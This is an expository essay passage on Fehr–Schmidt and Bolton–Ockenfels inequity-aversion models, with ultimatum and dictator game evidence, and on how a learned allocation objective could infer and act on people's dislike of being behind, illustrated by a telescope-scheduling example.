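# Inequity-aversion models from behavioral economics as inputs to learned allocation objectives

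## From a dislike of inequality to a rule for dividing resources

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to reduce the differences between it and other people's. Economists found it in laboratory experiments, where many people turn down money if taking it would leave them well behind somebody else. Around 2000, two pairs of economists turned this behavior into utility functions, which are formulas that put a number on how much a person likes an outcome. Most later work uses the formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In the version by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, a person cares about their own payoff and their share of the total. Researchers in artificial intelligence also estimate utility functions from people's choices, then build systems that maximize them. If such a system divides resources among people, its rule for dividing them can come to include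 a dislike of having less than others.

Suppose two astronomers, Ana and Tom, have equal claims on a telescope and ten hours each. Ten more hours come free on nights when only Ana's star is above the horizon, so Tom cannot use them, and nobody can save them for later. The scheduling system can give them to Ana, so that she has twenty hours and Tom still has ten, or it can leave the telescope idle, so that they have ten each. Tom would mind if Ana got the extra hours. Should the system give them to her?

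People in the scheduler's position often waste a resource rather than divide it unequally. In *Waste management* (2015), Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso found that people would rather give two equally deserving employees a 100-dollar gift card each than give one of them 50 dollars more, even when the extra card was about to expire. The researchers think people do this mainly to avoid looking partial. In the experiments in *Not taking responsibility*, participants similarly threw a reward away rather than pick which of two equally deserving people should have it, but they did so less often when a random device could pick. A lottery still leaves one person with more, so inequality can't have been their only concern. The choosers also weren't at risk of falling behind anyone themselves, so their reluctance differs from Tom's. A program given only the discarded rewards as data could still reasonably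 infer that people dislike inequality.

### Where the objective comes from

The scheduling system needs some function to maximize when it decides who gets what. That function is its allocation objective. A designer can write one down directly, or can rely on preference learning, which means fitting a utility or reward function to people's observed choices, votes or ratings. The usual model of choice takes one line. A person facing options $a$ and $b$ picks $a$ with probability

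$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,[u(a)-u(b)]}}$$

where $u$ is the unknown utility and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the person follows it. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is a coin toss; at very high $\lambda$ the person nearly always takes the better option. The learner looks for the $u$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Developers of chatbots use the same logistic model to turn people's comparisons of answers into a reward, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and only the difference between the two scores matters.

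Knowing Ana's and Tom's utilities isn't enough to decide how to allocate the ten hours, because somebody has to weigh one against the other. A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities or incomes into one number, which is used to rank allocations. The utilitarian version adds the utilities up, and another uses only the lowest. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that economists have mostly used functions of personal utilities, commonly their sum. The welfare function can also be learned. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, give methods for recovering a policy maker's welfare function from past judgments about who should have what.

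*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that reward learning on many people's choices can act as a hidden social welfare function, so a developer may adopt one without thinking about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that, where the fit has a solution, it ranks options as a Borda count does, a voting rule in which an option earns a point each time a voter prefers it to another option. A dislike of being behind can therefore enter an allocation objective through the individual utilities or through the judgments from which a system learns how to combine them.

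### Two games

Much of the early evidence came from two simple games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. According to Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, the great majority of offers lie between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time. If players cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would offer the smallest possible amount.

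In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other can't reject the division, so a selfish dictator keeps everything. Dictators give away between 10 and 25 percent on average, which fear of rejection can't explain. The most common gifts are nothing and exactly half.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects a low offer gives up money to avoid ending up behind. A dictator starts out ahead, and one who gives money away narrows that lead. A formula that covers both games must let the same person place a negative value on another's money when behind and a positive value on it when ahead.

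### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, do this with two parameters. For two people, $i$ and $j$, with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the utility of person $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. If $i$ has less than $j$, $i$'s utility falls by $\alpha_i$ per unit of the gap, and if $i$ has more, it falls by $\beta_i$ per unit. The parameter $\alpha$ measures aversion to disadvantageous inequality (having less than others), and $\beta$ measures aversion to advantageous inequality (having more). Economists often call them envy and guilt, though these names imply motives that the formula doesn't contain.

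Fehr and Schmidt require α to be at least as large as β, and β to be at least 0 and below 1. The first restriction reflects older evidence that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Requiring β to be at least 0 excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but find that they hardly affect the outcome of the games in question. β must be below 1 because a person with β equal to 1 would throw a dollar away just to shrink their own lead, which seems very implausible. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. There is no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind will give up one dollar to make the other person lose 1.25, and Fehr and Schmidt think a few people are like that.

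*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pools estimates from forty articles and reports more moderate averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. If both astronomers have these values and their payoffs are counted in hours, ten hours each gives both a utility of 10. If Ana then gets the ten spare hours, her utility rises to 20 − 0.331 × 10 = 16.69. Tom is now ten hours behind her, so his utility falls to 10 − 0.467 × 10 = 5.33, a drop of nearly half, although he still has the same ten hours of telescope time.

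With $n$ people the formula compares person $i$ with each of the others and averages the gaps:

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

Dividing by $n-1$ keeps the penalties from growing just because the group is larger, but it also makes the choice of group important. If Tom compares himself with fifty colleagues, all of whom have ten hours except Ana, her extra hours lower his utility by 0.09 instead of 4.67. In a laboratory the natural group is everyone in the game, and the natural standard of fairness among strangers with randomly assigned roles is an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt say that elsewhere both are empirical questions. Anyone designing a system to schedule telescopes would have to choose a comparison group and a standard of fairness. The formula is also self-centered, in that Tom minds gaps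 between himself and others but not gaps between two other people.

### The same formula as weights

Collecting terms makes it easier to see what an allocator would do with these preferences. In the two-person case,

$$U_i = (1+\alpha_i)\,x_i - \alpha_i\,x_j \quad \text{when } i \text{ is behind}$$

$$U_i = (1-\beta_i)\,x_i + \beta_i\,x_j \quad \text{when } i \text{ is ahead}$$

So a person who is behind puts a weight of $1+\alpha$ on their own payoff and $-\alpha$ on the other person's, while a person who is ahead puts $1-\beta$ on their own and $\beta$ on the other's. With the average values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Tom weighs his own hours at 1.467 and Ana's at −0.467 when he is behind. Ana, who is then ahead, weighs her own hours at 0.669 and Tom's at 0.331.

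Because the model subtracts a penalty for inequality, a system that maximized Tom's utility alone could raise it by taking hours from Ana and giving them to no one, as long as she stayed ahead of him. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means lowering the payoff of the better-off without raising anyone else's. Tom would even give up one hour of his own for each 3.1 that Ana lost. Whether the system would still level down once Ana's utility counts as well depends on the sizes of α and β and on how the system combines the two utilities.

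The sign convention for α differs between papers. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of this literature, uses α for the weight on the other person's payoff, so a dislike of being behind appears as a negative α. Copying a value of α into code that uses the opposite convention would turn that dislike into a preference for raising the other person's payoff.

### What a learner would fit

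The formula suits preference learning because utility is a weighted sum of three measurable quantities: one's own payoff, how far one is behind and how far one is ahead. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a model of this general kind, in which utility is linear in an option's features and choices follow a logistic rule. Fitting the weights on the two gaps, relative to the weight on one's own payoff, yields α and β. The procedure imposes Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions only if the designer adds them.

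Two results in Fehr and Charness's review are enough to estimate α and λ. In experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, students chose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. When the choice was between 400 each and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other, 69 percent took the unequal option. When the unequal option cost the chooser 25, leaving them 375 and the other person 750, 50 percent took it. The 50 percent figure implies that the average chooser is indifferent, so 375 − 375α = 400, which gives α = −0.07. The 69 percent figure then gives a λ of about 0.034. A learner that fitted one α to everybody would therefore model people as slightly liking others to have more, even when they themselves are behind.

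That is far from Nunnari and Pozzi's 0.467. In the first choice, 31 percent denied another person 350 at no gain to themselves. Some may have been indifferent and picked at random, but a learner that pools everyone into a single number cannot distinguish them from people who preferred that the money go unpaid.

Other data would give no information about α. When several responders compete for one offer, a responder who refuses can't prevent an unequal outcome, because someone else will accept. Fehr and Schmidt show that even strongly inequity-averse people may then take a very low offer. Manski proves a related result for settings in which each person's choices have a negligible effect on everyone else: under certain conditions on their preferences, people choose exactly as selfish people would, although they might sacrifice some of their own prosperity for equality if they set policy. A system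 that learned only from purchases would probably estimate α to be near zero even if the buyers disliked inequality.

Even a model that fits people's choices well may not identify the motive behind them. A responder who rejects two dollars out of ten may dislike the gap, or may want to punish a greedy proposer. The second motive is a form of reciprocity, which means rewarding kind acts and punishing unkind ones, whatever the resulting distribution. Both motives produce the same rejection, and so the same estimate of α. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes this criticism of preference models in general, which record what people chose but can't represent why.

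### Predicting, measuring and deciding

Suppose a learner has nonetheless fitted α = 0.467 for Tom, and the number is accurate. A designer could use it in three quite different ways.

One use of the model is to predict which offers Tom will accept. In an ultimatum game over ten dollars, rejecting gives him a utility of zero, and accepting gives him less than that if the offer is under about $2.40, so he should reject any offer below that amount. Anyone can test this prediction by making him offers. For this use, it doesn't matter whether his motive is noble or petty.

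Another use is to measure how well off Tom is. This involves a much stronger claim, that the drop from 10 to 5.33 is a real loss to him, comparable to losing nearly five hours on the telescope. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories on which welfare consists in satisfying a person's preferences from the more cautious view that preferences are only evidence of welfare. On the cautious view, a great deal depends on whether Tom was looking after his own interests when he chose. If he rejected low offers to teach proposers a lesson, his α is weak evidence of how he feels when the schedule comes out.

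The remaining use is to decide what people should get. Here Tom's dislike of being behind counts as a reason against giving Ana the hours. One could accept that he suffers and still deny that this gives him any say over hours he can't use. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who says the usual practice is to leave out both altruism and jealousy so that allocations don't depend on "the contingent distribution of benevolent and malevolent feelings among the population". That rule would drop both α and β, so neither Tom's dislike of being behind nor Ana's discomfort at being ahead would count. Fehr and Charness argue instead that if people are inequality averse, it makes little sense to compute optimal policies as though everyone cared only about their own consumption. They appeal to the commitment of economics to respect people's preferences. Manski also wants welfare functions to reflect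 people's actual preferences.

People disagree about using α to measure welfare and to decide who gets what, but hardly anyone objects to using it for prediction. Writers on AI have had the same argument about preferences in general. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), it is unclear why the preferences people reveal in their behavior should have any authority over what artificial agents ought to do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the way most approaches to alignment combine a descriptive claim, that people roughly maximize a utility function, with a normative one, that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences, summed over people if necessary.

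In software, a developer can easily put the α used to predict Tom's choices into the objective without having to justify doing so. Even when α is used only for prediction, it can change the division without anyone deciding that it should. If Tom has a veto, a system designed only to reach a deal will offer him at least 2.40 out of ten because of his α, where it might otherwise have offered a few cents.

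For any set of choices, votes or ratings, and any system trained on them, we therefore need to know whether a learner would infer that people mind being behind, and how strongly. We also need to know whether an allocator that maximized the inferred objective would give Ana her ten hours or leave the telescope idle.

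## Rejected offers in the ultimatum game

In September 1977 the organizers of a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists gave Werner Güth, a new economics professor in Cologne, 1,000 German marks to run experiments. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) recall that bargaining experiments then usually had people negotiate face to face, so looks, acquaintance and talk could affect the outcome. Güth wanted the simplest bargain possible, with one offer and one answer. He ran the first ultimatum game with the help of two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, and the three published it in 1982.

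Fehr and Schmidt list 79 offers from that experiment, over sums of 4 to 10 marks. Of these offers, 61 percent would have given the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and 8 percent would have given less than 20 percent. The most common offer was an equal split. Later experiments had similar results. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites a 2004 analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues that pooled 75 ultimatum games. Proposers offered 40 percent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of the positive offers.

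The 16 percent rejection rate is an average over the offers that proposers chose to make, few of which were low. Of 875 offers in Fehr and Schmidt's table, only 3.8 percent were below a fifth of the sum. Ordinary records of the game would therefore give a learner very few examples of the offers that people are likely to refuse. The rejection rate of about one half for such offers is also uncertain, since Güth and Kocher describe acceptance as falling quickly towards zero below 20 percent of the sum.

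Offers are weak evidence of generosity. Because responders often reject low offers, a proposer who cares only about money earns the most by offering 40 to 50 percent. A learner that saw only the offers therefore couldn't tell a generous proposer from a selfish one trying to avoid rejection. Responders have no such strategic motive, at least in a game played once between strangers, so economists estimate α from their decisions.

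The rejections may not just be mistakes. Some economists have built models in which responders unlearn the mistake very slowly because rejecting fifty cents costs them little. In *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity*, Fehr and Schmidt (2000) reply that the decision is too simple for people to get it systematically wrong. Also, in the logistic model of choice, random error alone cannot push the rejection rate for a positive offer above one half if α is zero, because accepting has the higher utility. In one experiment, 56 percent of responders turned down two units out of ten, which is above that limit.

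### Larger stakes and other societies

Responders who reject an offer of two dollars might not reject one of two hundred. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith compared games over 10 and 100 dollars in the United States and found that the larger sum had no effect. Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with stakes of up to three months' income. According to Fehr and Schmidt, her proposers offered the same shares as at lower stakes, and her responders rejected slightly less often. In a Slovak experiment by Slonim and Roth, responders also became a little less willing to reject at high stakes, but only after several rounds.

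The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that raising the stakes won't change the lowest share a responder will accept. If every payoff is ten times larger, the responder's gain from accepting and the penalty for being behind both grow tenfold. The small drop in rejections suggests that this prediction is only approximately true. The evidence doesn't cover stakes far above three months' income, which matters if an allocator is to divide something like housing or medical care.

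Differences between places are larger. Roth and colleagues (1991) ran the same game in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia. Proposers offered most in the United States and Yugoslavia and least in Israel, and responders in the United States and Yugoslavia rejected significantly more often than those in Japan and Israel. Oosterbeek and colleagues later found no significant differences in offers, but they grouped countries by continent, which could hide differences between countries on the same continent.

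*Social preferences across different populations* recounts how Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in small-scale societies rather than universities. They measured each society's market integration in five ways and found that proposers in more integrated societies offered more. Responders' behavior also varies between groups. In a comparison in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 percent, and the farmers were much less willing to accept low offers than the other group. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero.

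These people may not differ in how much they mind being behind. *Social preferences across different populations* points out that an offer of 30 percent looks greedy to someone who expects half and generous to someone who expects a tenth. The formula measures every gap from an equal split, so a learner would have to record a difference in expectations as a difference in α. Expectations can also shift within one society. In experiments by Güth and Reinhard Tietz, participants bid for the two roles in an auction and paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly anyone then split equally, and offers were around a third.

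### Reading α off the lowest acceptable offer

Let the sum be 1 and let the proposer offer a share $s$ below one half. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $1-s$, so the responder is behind by $1-2s$. If the responder rejects, both get nothing and there is no gap, which gives a utility of zero. Accepting is therefore at least as good as rejecting if

$$s - \alpha(1-2s) \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

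A responder with α = 0.5 rejects any offer below 0.25 of the sum. The threshold rises to 0.33 at α = 1 and 0.44 at α = 4, but stays below one half however large α is. A responder offered more than half would get more than the proposer, and could remove that gap only by rejecting the offer and leaving both with nothing, so anyone with β below 1 accepts. Fehr and Schmidt proved this rule in 1999 and showed that a proposer with β below 0.5 who knew the responder's α would offer the threshold.

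A learner runs the rule backwards. If $s^*$ is the lowest share that a person accepts, then

$$\alpha = \frac{s^*}{1-2s^*}$$

Someone who accepts three dollars out of ten but nothing less has an α of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Likewise, if half of all responders reject a fifth of the sum, half have an α above one third. Almost half of the Kenyan farmers rejected 30 percent, so those farmers each have an α above 0.75. Fehr and Schmidt based their 1999 calibration of α on rejection data of this kind.

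However, α becomes much more sensitive to the lowest acceptable share as that share approaches half. Raising the share from 0.10 to 0.15 raises α from 0.125 to about 0.21, but raising it from 0.40 to 0.45 raises α from 2 to 4.5. If proposers can offer only whole dollars out of ten, a person who rejects four and accepts five could have an α of 2.5 or of 250, so a few such people can dominate the average α.

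The ultimatum game can't detect a negative α, because someone who is happy for others to have more accepts every offer, and so does someone who cares only about money. The students' choices in Charness and Rabin's experiments implied an average α of about −0.07, but an ultimatum game could only have produced an estimate of zero or above. A learner that estimated α only from ultimatum games would therefore tend to exaggerate how much people mind being behind.

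Responders' thresholds also depend on how experimenters measure them. Many experimenters have responders state their lowest acceptable offer in advance, which is convenient because proposers make so few low offers. In their pooled data, Cochard and Flage find that responders demand significantly more when asked this way than when they respond to an actual offer. Responders also demand more when the players divide a loss. In a typical version, each player receives ten dollars and the two must then agree on how to share a loss of ten. If the responder refuses, both lose their ten dollars. The possible final payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game, so a formula that contains only payoffs can represent the extra demand only as a larger α. Cochard and Flage's own model adds a separate parameter for it.

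### The same offer with different alternatives

If a proposer keeps eight dollars out of ten and offers two, the Fehr–Schmidt formula depends only on those two payoffs. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether the proposer's alternatives also matter. They limited the proposer to two possible offers, the 8/2 split and an alternative that they varied. According to Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey, 45 percent of responders rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5, but only 9 percent did when it was 10/0.

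A responder should reject an offer of two out of ten if α is above one third. A learner given only the payoffs and the responders' decisions would therefore estimate that either 45 percent or 9 percent of people have an α above one third, depending on what other offer the proposer could have made.

People's judgments of kindness follow a similar pattern. For *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of divisions of ten Swiss francs from −100 to +100. When the other person kept eight francs and gave the student two, the rating averaged −71.9 if the other person could have chosen any division in whole francs. It averaged −47.7 if the only alternative was to keep two and give eight, apparently because students didn't expect others to put themselves at a disadvantage. It averaged −31.5 if the other person had no choice, and −9.1 if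 every alternative was worse for the student.

In 1995, Sally Blount compared the lowest offers responders would accept in an ordinary ultimatum game with those in two versions that had no greedy proposer. A computer generated the offer at random in one version, and a third party with no stake made it in the other. Responders accepted substantially less from the computer. They didn't accept significantly less from the third party, which is odd if they reject low offers to punish greed.

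The experiment had flaws that may explain this. As Fehr and Schmidt note, participants in two of the three treatments made decisions for both roles before learning which one they had. In one treatment Blount deceived participants about who made the offers and paid them a flat fee whatever they chose. Theo Offerman avoided these problems in a 1999 experiment in which responders knew that their decision affected a real person's earnings. They were 67 percent more likely to reduce the other person's payoff when that person had deliberately made a low offer than when a computer had generated it.

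Rejection also depends on what the players know. Kagel, Kim and Moser had people bargain over 100 chips, and in one treatment each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal splits much more often if they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value.

In all these experiments a rejection still eliminates the gap, so dislike of the gap could be part of the explanation. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher removed that possibility by comparing two games in which the proposer chose between 5/5 and 8/2. In the ordinary version, 56 percent of responders rejected 8/2. In the other, a rejection took two units from each player, which turned 8/2 into 6/0 and left the gap at six. The formula predicts no rejections there, because a responder would give up two units without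 narrowing the gap, but 19 percent still rejected. No value of α can explain these rejections, so a learner with nothing else in its model would have to treat them as random error.

Fehr and Schmidt conclude that 19 of the 56 rejections, roughly a third, fit a pure taste for punishment. That may be an underestimate, because punishment is less effective in the modified game. A responder who gives up two units there costs the proposer only two, compared with eight in the ordinary game, so someone who wanted to punish might not reject the offer.

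### Why some rejections remain

α is still useful despite this evidence. Some of Blount's responders rejected low offers from a computer, and a significant number of responders in Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments rejected 8/2 when the proposer had no alternative. A theory in which people respond only to intentions predicts no rejections in either case. The students in Zurich also rated an unavoidable 8/2 well below zero. Even Falk and Fischbacher's theory of intentions includes a concern for the outcome itself.

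One way to model rejected offers in the ultimatum game is to multiply an outcome term by an intention factor. The outcome term is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's. The intention factor is a number between 0 and 1, which equals 1 if the proposer could have been friendlier without ending up behind and is lower otherwise. A responder whose intention factor stays above zero even when the proposer had no choice will still reject some offers from a machine.

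Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out for a practical reason. When utility depends on why someone acted, the analysis has to include beliefs about other people's beliefs. The leading model of that kind in 1999 covered only two-person games, and they wanted to study markets and groups. They also argued that their formula captures intentions implicitly. This is a reasonable defense if the purpose is to predict behavior in similar games, where α can stand for both motives.

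The direction of the effect of intentions seems well supported, but its size is uncertain. *Reciprocal Motives* used a similar small ultimatum game under a different design, with two dictator games as controls, and its participants behaved differently from those of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher. Designers therefore should not build the figures of 45 and 9 percent into a system as constants.

### Moral concerns

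People may reject low offers because they think it is right to do so. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) examines this by adding a parameter κ to the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Each player chooses an offer and a lowest acceptable offer before learning their role. κ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the weight a player puts on how well they would do if the other player made the same two choices. Someone who demands more than they would offer would do badly in that case, since two such people could never reach a deal.

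They prove that moral concern alone does not lead to rejection. For any κ below 1, a player rejects some positive offers if and only if α is above zero. But in most cases κ raises the threshold of a player who already has a positive α. If money has constant value to the player, the lowest acceptable share becomes

$$s^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-\kappa+2\alpha}$$

as long as the player would offer at least that much. (Their estimates put 91 of 96 participants in an earlier experiment in this position.) A morally concerned player puts less weight on the money from a particular deal, so the dislike of being behind counts for more in the decision.

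A learner that ignores κ and uses the ordinary conversion will infer α/(1−κ) instead of α. For example, a player with α = 0.2 and κ = 0.5 has a threshold of 0.22, from which the learner infers an α of 0.4, twice the true value.

The theorem doesn't settle why people reject offers, because Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe leave reciprocity out of the model. They were interested in how behavior in the ultimatum game relates to giving in the dictator game, which reciprocity doesn't explain. Without it, α is the only parameter that could make a player turn down money. They call a positive α spite, but in their model it means only a dislike of having less than the other player.

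Their estimates suggest that people with similar thresholds can differ widely in generosity. The model predicts rejections from two types of people, one that gives nothing in the dictator game and one that gives away a substantial share. Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) likewise cite two studies in which responders' lowest acceptable offers correlated only weakly with generosity in other games. A person's rejection of low offers therefore gives a learner little evidence about how that person would treat someone worse off.

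### One responder, two values of α

A learner that ignores intentions can infer very different values of α for the same person. Suppose Tom, the astronomer who would mind if Ana got the spare telescope hours, plays a series of ten-dollar ultimatum games. He accepts three dollars or more when a person makes the offer, and one dollar or more when a random device makes it. Given only the payoffs, the learner estimates his α as 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 from the games with people and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 from the games with the device.

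Tom's preferences needn't have changed between the two. A simplified version of Falk and Fischbacher's idea gives him a utility from accepting of

$$s - (\alpha + \rho\,\theta)(1-2s)$$

where θ is 1 if a person chose the offer freely and 0 if a device drew it, and ρ measures how much he resents a deliberately low offer. With α = 0.125 and ρ = 0.625, this produces both of his thresholds. Without θ, the learner has to add the resentment to α.

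Mixing the two kinds of game doesn't by itself separate α from ρ. Suppose every offer in the data is two dollars, half from people and half from the device, and Tom refuses every offer from a person and accepts every offer from the device. The logistic model fits his 50% acceptance rate by making him indifferent at two dollars, which implies an α of one third. That value predicts neither his refusals nor his acceptances. To separate the two parameters, the learner needs data on who made each offer and what else they could have offered.

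A scheduling system that adds up the two astronomers' utilities could use these numbers to decide whether to give Ana the ten spare telescope hours. If her β is 0.331, as in the pooled estimates, the hours raise her utility by 6.69. If Tom's α is 0.75, his utility falls by 7.5, so the system leaves the telescope idle. If his α is 0.125, his utility falls by only 1.25, and Ana gets the hours.

The lower value seems better here. Nobody was greedy towards Tom, and Ana can use the hours only because her star happens to be above the horizon. But the system would choose between two people without a stake of its own, so it resembles Blount's third party more than her random device. Her responders were not significantly more willing to accept low offers from a third party. If Tom blames the system, or the people who run it, he may resent the schedule much as he would a low offer from a person. The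 higher value might then still predict whether he complains, but it would overstate how much he minds Ana having more.

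## Dictator games and three-person divisions

People who reject ultimatum offers may be reacting to the proposer as well as to the payoffs. Dictator games remove the first motive, because the other player has done nothing to resent. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that 64 percent of dictators gave something. The average gift was 28.3 percent of the sum, slightly above the range that Fehr and Schmidt report. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked the analysis and confirmed nearly all of it, but they found that dictators give less when they can also take money from the other player, where Engel had found no significant effect.

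A dictator starts out ahead, so these gifts are evidence about β. If the sum is 1 and the dictator gives away a share $s$ of up to one half, the Fehr–Schmidt utility is

$$U = (1-s) - \beta(1-2s) = (1-\beta) + (2\beta-1)\,s$$

α doesn't appear. It would matter only if the dictator gave away more than half, and nobody with these preferences does that, because it costs money and leaves the giver behind. Cochard and Flage derive what follows for β. If β is below 0.5, every unit given away lowers utility and the dictator keeps everything. If β is above 0.5, the dictator gives exactly half. At exactly 0.5, all gifts up to half are equally good.

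*Preferences over Income Distributions* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2007) reports that about a third of dictators in the classic version of the game gave nothing and about a fifth gave half. Nearly half gave other amounts, but the linear formula can explain a gift of, say, 20 percent only if β is exactly 0.5.

A learner that used the logistic model of choice would treat the in-between gifts as noise, but it would have trouble estimating β. The model multiplies utility differences by λ, which measures how reliably a person follows their preferences, so gifts of up to half determine only the product λ(2β − 1). A person with a β of 0.1 would therefore give in the same way as a person with a β of 0.4 and a λ four times as large.

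A dictator game can measure β if it varies the price of equality. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann had dictators choose between keeping £20, with nothing for the other player, and £x for each of them, for every whole number x from 0 to 20. Someone who switches to the equal division at £12 has a β of 0.4, because 20 − 20β = 12. Of 72 participants, 61 chose consistently. The switching points covered the whole range, from two people who preferred equality even at £0 each to six who never chose it, even at £20 each. The same people also played ultimatum games, and 38 percent had a β above their α, which Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions rule out.

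Dictator giving also depends heavily on the circumstances. It falls by about half when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. When Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren combined that anonymity with a quiz in which dictators earned the money they were to divide, 92 to 97 percent of them gave nothing. A β learned from windfalls may therefore be a poor guide to how people share what they think they have earned. If Ana won her telescope time in a competition, she might feel much less uneasy about having more of it than Tom.

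### The Bolton–Ockenfels model

Bolton and Ockenfels published their model in 2000. A person in it cares about their own payoff $x_i$ and their share of everyone's payoffs taken together:

$$U_i = U_i(x_i,\sigma_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

If everyone gets nothing, the model sets the share at $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people. For a given share, more money is never worse. For a given amount of money, utility is highest when the share is exactly $1/n$, and it falls at an increasing rate as the share moves away from that point in either direction. A simple function with these properties is linear in money and quadratic in the share:

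$$U_i = a\,x_i - \frac{b}{2}\left(\sigma_i - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the weight on money and $b$ the weight on getting a fair share. A dictator who divides a sum $c$ and has this utility gives away a share of $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{ac}{b}$, or nothing if that number is negative. The model can therefore explain gifts between zero and half. A dictator with $b/a = 33.3$ gives away 20 percent of ten dollars but keeps all of twenty, because in this version the utility from money grows with the sum and the penalty for an unfair share doesn't.

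Bolton and Ockenfels's model does not easily explain equal splits. Taking slightly more than half barely reduces fairness and still brings in money, so the model predicts that a dictator who values money at all will do so. Yet giving exactly half is one of the most common choices. Bolton and Ockenfels account for this by assuming that some people put no value on extra money, but Engelmann and Strobel point out that this contradicts another of the model's assumptions.

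Because only the share counts, the model can also fail to account for an obvious gap in payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt discuss Colin Camerer's ultimatum game, in which a rejection leaves each player with a tenth of the proposed payoff instead of nothing. Rejecting doesn't change anyone's share, so a Bolton–Ockenfels responder accepts every offer. A Fehr–Schmidt responder rejects the same offers as in the ordinary game, because rejecting shrinks the gap to a tenth of its size.

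### A chooser with ten

The Bolton–Ockenfels and Fehr–Schmidt models usually agree when there are two people, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose someone has 10 and can decide whether two other people get 5 and 15 or 10 each. The total is 30 either way, so the chooser's share is always one third and a Bolton–Ockenfels chooser is indifferent. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser prefers 10 each because they compare themselves with each person separately. If the others get 5 and 15, the chooser is 5 ahead of one and 5 behind the other, which gives a utility of 10 − 2.5α − 2.5β, or about 8.0 at the average values that Nunnari and Pozzi report. If the others get 10 each, there is no penalty and the utility is 10.

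If the others instead have 3 and 20, the average is 11, and the chooser, who still has 10, is slightly below it. Destroying the poorest person's 3 would raise the chooser's share to exactly one third, which a Bolton–Ockenfels chooser would prefer. Destroying 3 of the richest person's 20 would have the same effect. Anyone's loss can thus relieve the chooser's dislike of being below the average, even the loss of someone much worse off. An allocator that maximized such a utility could level down the poorest person instead of the richest.

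In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel tested Fehr and Schmidt's model against Bolton and Ockenfels's in classrooms at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each student chose one of three ways to divide money among three people. The experimenters then drew groups and roles at random and carried out the choice of whoever became person 2. In one treatment, person 2 got 10 marks under every option, and the other two got 17 and 9, 18 and 5, or 19 and 1. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts 17 and 9, while Bolton and Ockenfels's predicts 19 and 1 because only that option gives person 2 exactly a third of the total. Of 30 students, 26 chose 17 and 9, and two chose 19 and 1.

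This result supports Fehr and Schmidt less than it seems to, since 17 and 9 is also the option with the largest total and the most for the poorest person. In another treatment, person 2 always got 12. Bolton and Ockenfels predict the option with the largest total, 21 and 3, while Fehr and Schmidt predict 13 and 5. Twelve students chose 21 and 3, thirteen chose 13 and 5, and five chose the option in the middle. Many of them clearly cared about the total, which neither model includes as something people value.

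### Choices made from behind

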